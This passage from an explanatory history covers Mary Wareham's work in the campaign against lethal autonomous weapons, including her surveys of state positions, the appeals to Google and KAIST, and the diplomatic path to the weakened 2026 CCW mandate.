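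Wareham expanded this work in her survey of 97 countries for Human Rights Watch. She used public statements, working papers, UN recordings, official letters and the organisation's notes, and recorded which countries had attended the eight CCW meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2019. Eighty-five of the 97 countries belonged to the CCW.

The survey included 97 countries, four more than the October 2019 list, though none of them had first spoken in 2020. Luxembourg and Honduras, for example, had spoken in April 2018, but the campaign had not yet listed them. This suggests that the earlier lists were careful but incomplete.

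Wareham found that the vast majority of the 97 states considered human decision-making, control or judgment essential, but they agreed much less about what to do. Canada, Finland and Germany had each made some political commitment to a ban, but their diplomats were not supporting treaty negotiations. Germany's foreign minister had called for a ban in September 2018.

Human Rights Watch (2020) announced that most of the 97 countries wanted a new treaty and that 30 explicitly wanted a ban. The country entries match the figure of 30, but the claim of a majority for a treaty is harder to support, because the entries show only about 40 governments asking for new international rules in their own name. There seems to be a majority only if members of the Non-Aligned Movement count as supporters through the group's statements, which the Country Views list did not allow.

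### How strong was the support?

China was the most doubtful of the 30 states on the campaign's list. It called for a ban only on using the weapons, whereas the campaign's proposed treaty would also have banned their development and production. The campaign counted China but marked it with an asterisk. Wareham wrote in 2020 that China had not explicitly repeated its call since April 2018.

Some of the others gave little active support. Bolivia had spoken once, in April 2015, at the only meeting it attended. Egypt, Ghana, Namibia and Zimbabwe did not belong to the CCW, so they had no say in its decisions. That left 26 supporters, including China, among the convention's 125 members.

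Wareham named China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as the heaviest investors in autonomous weapons, with Australia and Turkey also investing. Of these eight states, only China had called for a ban. In October 2019, the campaign named the other seven and France as firm opponents of a ban.

Thirty supporting states could not overcome a veto of a protocol in the CCW, but they were a reasonable starting point for a separate treaty. However, being listed as a supporter did not commit a government to join such a process, pay for it or host a conference.

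### Why 98 states in 2026 is not growth from 30

In November 2026 the campaign, by then known as Stop Killer Robots, published a much larger count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count appeared midway through a CCW Review Conference that ended without settling whether future measures would be binding, as CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported.

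The 30 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while the 98 supported a legally binding instrument, which could include a ban but could also allow the weapons and regulate their use. South Africa, Sri Lanka and Luxembourg had all asked for a binding instrument by the end of 2019 without joining the ban list. In May 2018, when 26 states wanted a ban, a separate list showed 32 that wanted new law. That total is more comparable to the 98 than the ban totals are, although the two lists may not have used the same rules.

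Other recent totals also depend on which position was counted. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) counted more than 120 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. That month, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, counted more than 70 that accepted the expert group's draft text as a basis for negotiations. The group's mandate did not specify whether the result would be binding. Because these totals measure different positions, the differences between them do not show that support fell or rose.

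Counting group statements can change the total even more. The Non-Aligned Movement had about 125 members when it asked for a binding treaty in 2018. Counting all of them would have put the number of supporting states above 98 eight years before the campaign published that figure.

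## Wareham's public statements on AI and her work after 2021

Wareham warned about machines deciding whom to kill. She spoke much less about artificial intelligence in general, and only gradually began using the term in public.

### The dangers she named

In *Stop killer robots before it's too late* (2013), Wareham introduced the subject to Australian readers through armed drones, whose crews still choose the targets. She warned that machines working "without any human supervision" could take over this role, and that this would change how wars are fought. She did not mention artificial intelligence. She acknowledged that governments preoccupied with Syria would struggle to make time for a long-term problem, but wanted them to start at once.

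By September 2016, Wareham was describing future weapons that would use "sensors and artificial intelligence" to operate without meaningful human control. She spoke that month in Moscow at a conference of the PIR Center, a Russian security think tank. She said the weapons posed "such a threat to our humanity" that they justified a pre-emptive ban (Wareham, 2016, *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies*). She argued that machines lack the empathy that sometimes stops people from killing, and that they cannot understand the value of a life, so letting them take one denies the victim's dignity. She also said that courts might find nobody to punish for an unlawful attack, and that governments that said they had "no plans" for such weapons would probably change their minds once they thought a rival was building them.

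She also reminded the audience that Russia's delegation had told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that such machines could undermine the international legal system's ability to keep "minimal legal order".

These arguments vary in strength. Machines' lack of empathy could count for or against them, because they also don't feel the fear and hatred that lead soldiers to kill. Wareham argued that a legal duty of human control would let courts punish a commander who used a weapon without that control. This would close part of the accountability gap, but a commander might still escape punishment if a weapon under proper control did something unforeseeable. Her comparison of autonomous weapons with chemical and biological ones is stronger. Governments banned those partly because nobody can control where they go after release. The comparison fits a drone that searches a wide area for days better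 than a ship's gun that fires at missiles for a few seconds.

Her language was broader by November 2020. In a statement as campaign coordinator, Wareham (2020) began with the growing influence of "algorithmic thinking" on people's lives and the choices open to them. She called on people to value each other "not through calculation but through understanding", and treated weapons as the extreme case of a wider problem. She also said, "Highly militarised nations cannot be allowed to perpetuate hegemony through technology."

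She also now asked governments to prohibit "certain autonomous weapons systems" rather than fully autonomous weapons as a class, in line with the campaign's 2019 treaty paper. Since she was giving the campaign's position, the new wording may reflect what the coalition had agreed more than any change in her own thinking.

Two other phrases from 2020 sound closer to a warning about human extinction. When Human Rights Watch released her survey of 97 countries that August, Wareham said people now widely saw the removal of human control from the use of force as "a grave threat to humanity" that, like climate change, needed urgent action by many governments. She was comparing the responses the two problems need, since no country can deal with either alone, and did not claim that the dangers were equally large.

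The survey also called the weapons an "existential threat to humanity". The phrase appears to refer to the loss of human control over killing and the moral, legal and security problems that would follow, rather than to human extinction. In Moscow, too, "our humanity" had meant a moral quality at least as much as humankind.

Some AI researchers have a different fear, that systems more capable than people could escape human control. Wareham's opinion of that fear is harder to establish. The best clue is *Want To Worry About AI? Then Worry About This…*, the title of a March 2018 article that Human Rights Watch lists under her name. It suggests that she wanted to direct public anxiety about AI toward weapons, though a title is slight evidence of what she thought about other fears about AI.

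### Appeals to the AI industry

Wareham valued AI researchers as allies. In Moscow she said that more than 3,000 of them supported a ban, and noted that Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, had called for a ban in evidence to the British Parliament that June.

In February 2018, Wareham joined a Munich Security Conference panel on AI and modern conflict, where Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, spoke in favour of a ban. His support was useful because he was clearly not a disarmament campaigner, but NATO's main military powers did not adopt his position.

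In March 2018 the press revealed Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The campaign wrote to Google that month, asking it to pledge never to help develop fully autonomous weapons and to support a ban on them. People still chose the targets, so Maven was not such a weapon, but an autonomous weapon would need software that can find people and vehicles in video.

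In April more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some later resigned over it. In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

Google's employees probably deserve most of the credit for the promise, because the company needed their skills and newspapers around the world covered their protest. The campaign sent its letter before the protest became public, but that timing is weak evidence that the letter influenced either the staff or the management. Google removed the promise from its principles in February 2025, which supports Wareham's view that voluntary commitments could not replace a treaty.

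The other appeal concerned KAIST, a South Korean technology university that had opened a centre for military AI research with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems in February 2018. The campaign wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha. In early April, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, and more than 50 colleagues abroad announced a boycott of KAIST. Its president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

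The boycott threatened KAIST directly, unlike a letter to a minister, so Walsh and his colleagues deserve more credit for the result. The campaign may have had more influence on what KAIST promised, since "meaningful human control" was the campaign's standard. However, the promise allowed the research centre to stay open, and outsiders had no obvious way to check what the centre did.

### The handover and Wareham's later work

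Article 36 took over from Wareham in March 2021. The campaign said the change was meant to give the coalition more public faces, while her staff biography gives only the date. The campaign was renamed Stop Killer Robots that year and later had its own executive director, a post Nicole van Rooijen held by the November 2026 Review Conference.

Wareham remained advocacy director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch until 2024. She then became deputy director of the division's successor, the Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, responsible for the arms programme. This is the latest post listed in her Human Rights Watch biography.

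She spent much of her time defending the older treaties on cluster munitions and landmines. She opposed the American decisions to send Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel landmines in 2024. She also opposed Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention, which took effect in March 2025 and was the first by any country. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

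These withdrawals weakened the precedent on which the killer robots campaign had relied. The stigma Jody Williams had counted on did not stop countries from withdrawing when they feared invasion by a neighbour outside the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put the same governments in a similar position, and they might refuse to join. Still, most members of the older treaties stayed. In the autumn of 2026, governments met in Laos on cluster munitions and in Geneva on autonomous weapons, according to *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026).

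### From the 2021 Review Conference to the General Assembly

The campaign had wanted real progress by the December 2021 Review Conference. Many governments asked for negotiations on a treaty, but Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed. The conference gave the expert group ten more days in 2022 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

In November 2022 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic called on governments to negotiate the treaty outside the CCW. Their report, with Bonnie Docherty again as lead writer, proposed that willing states hold their own conference, as they had for landmines, or that the UN General Assembly vote to open negotiations, as it had for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

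Wareham had already said in Moscow in 2016 that if the CCW failed to continue its work "in a substantial way", supporters of a ban could take it to another forum. She also said that the campaign supported talks in the CCW, "but not at any cost". The 2022 report gave governments a detailed plan, but they still needed a country to lead it.

Some governments began to meet elsewhere. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in February 2023, where Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty. Austria held a much larger international conference in Vienna in April 2024, but states did not negotiate a treaty at either one.

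The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. The Assembly asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to report on governments' views. In December 2024 it adopted another resolution, by 166 votes to 3, which set up informal consultations in New York the following May. In November 2025, 156 states backed a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Russia and the United States were among the five that opposed it, though the United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

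These votes show that nearly every government was willing to discuss the weapons in a forum without a veto. They are poor evidence of support for a treaty because a state could vote for a report or two days of consultations without accepting any new law. None of the resolutions opened negotiations, although Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had asked governments in October 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026.

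Meanwhile, in 2023 CCW members gave the expert group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, prepared a draft in 2024 and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

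The group agreed on a text in early September 2026, Arab News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But the United States and Russia had heavily weakened it, Magnus Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and the article openly criticizes both countries.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

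Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Review Conference open negotiations. A few days before delegates met, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on the Monday. A clear majority still backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported finishing within a year. Løvold followed the drafts as delegates rewrote them over the rest of the week.

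| Time | Proposed task for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
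| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two o'clock on Saturday morning, supporters of a treaty had already given up a guarantee of binding rules. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations, though some delegates took this for a tactic. Løvold relied on corridor talk for this part of the story, but the main facts match the news reports.

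The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that governments had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. CNA's article of the same title (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

Reactions to the mandate differed. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a foreign ministry release reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". ABC News also quoted Max Tegmark, a founder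 of the Future of Life Institute, who objected that governments had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

The mandate's wording did advance a little. In 2021 governments told the experts to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate the "elements" of an instrument. Now they were to produce the instrument itself by a set date. But an instrument can be a political declaration, and the final wording no longer required it to prohibit or restrict anything. Any one of the CCW's 128 members could also block the result in 2028.

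Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would have to seek them outside the CCW. The decision in Geneva does not prevent that, but it may make governments harder to recruit, since those that would rather not choose can say the experts should have their two years first.
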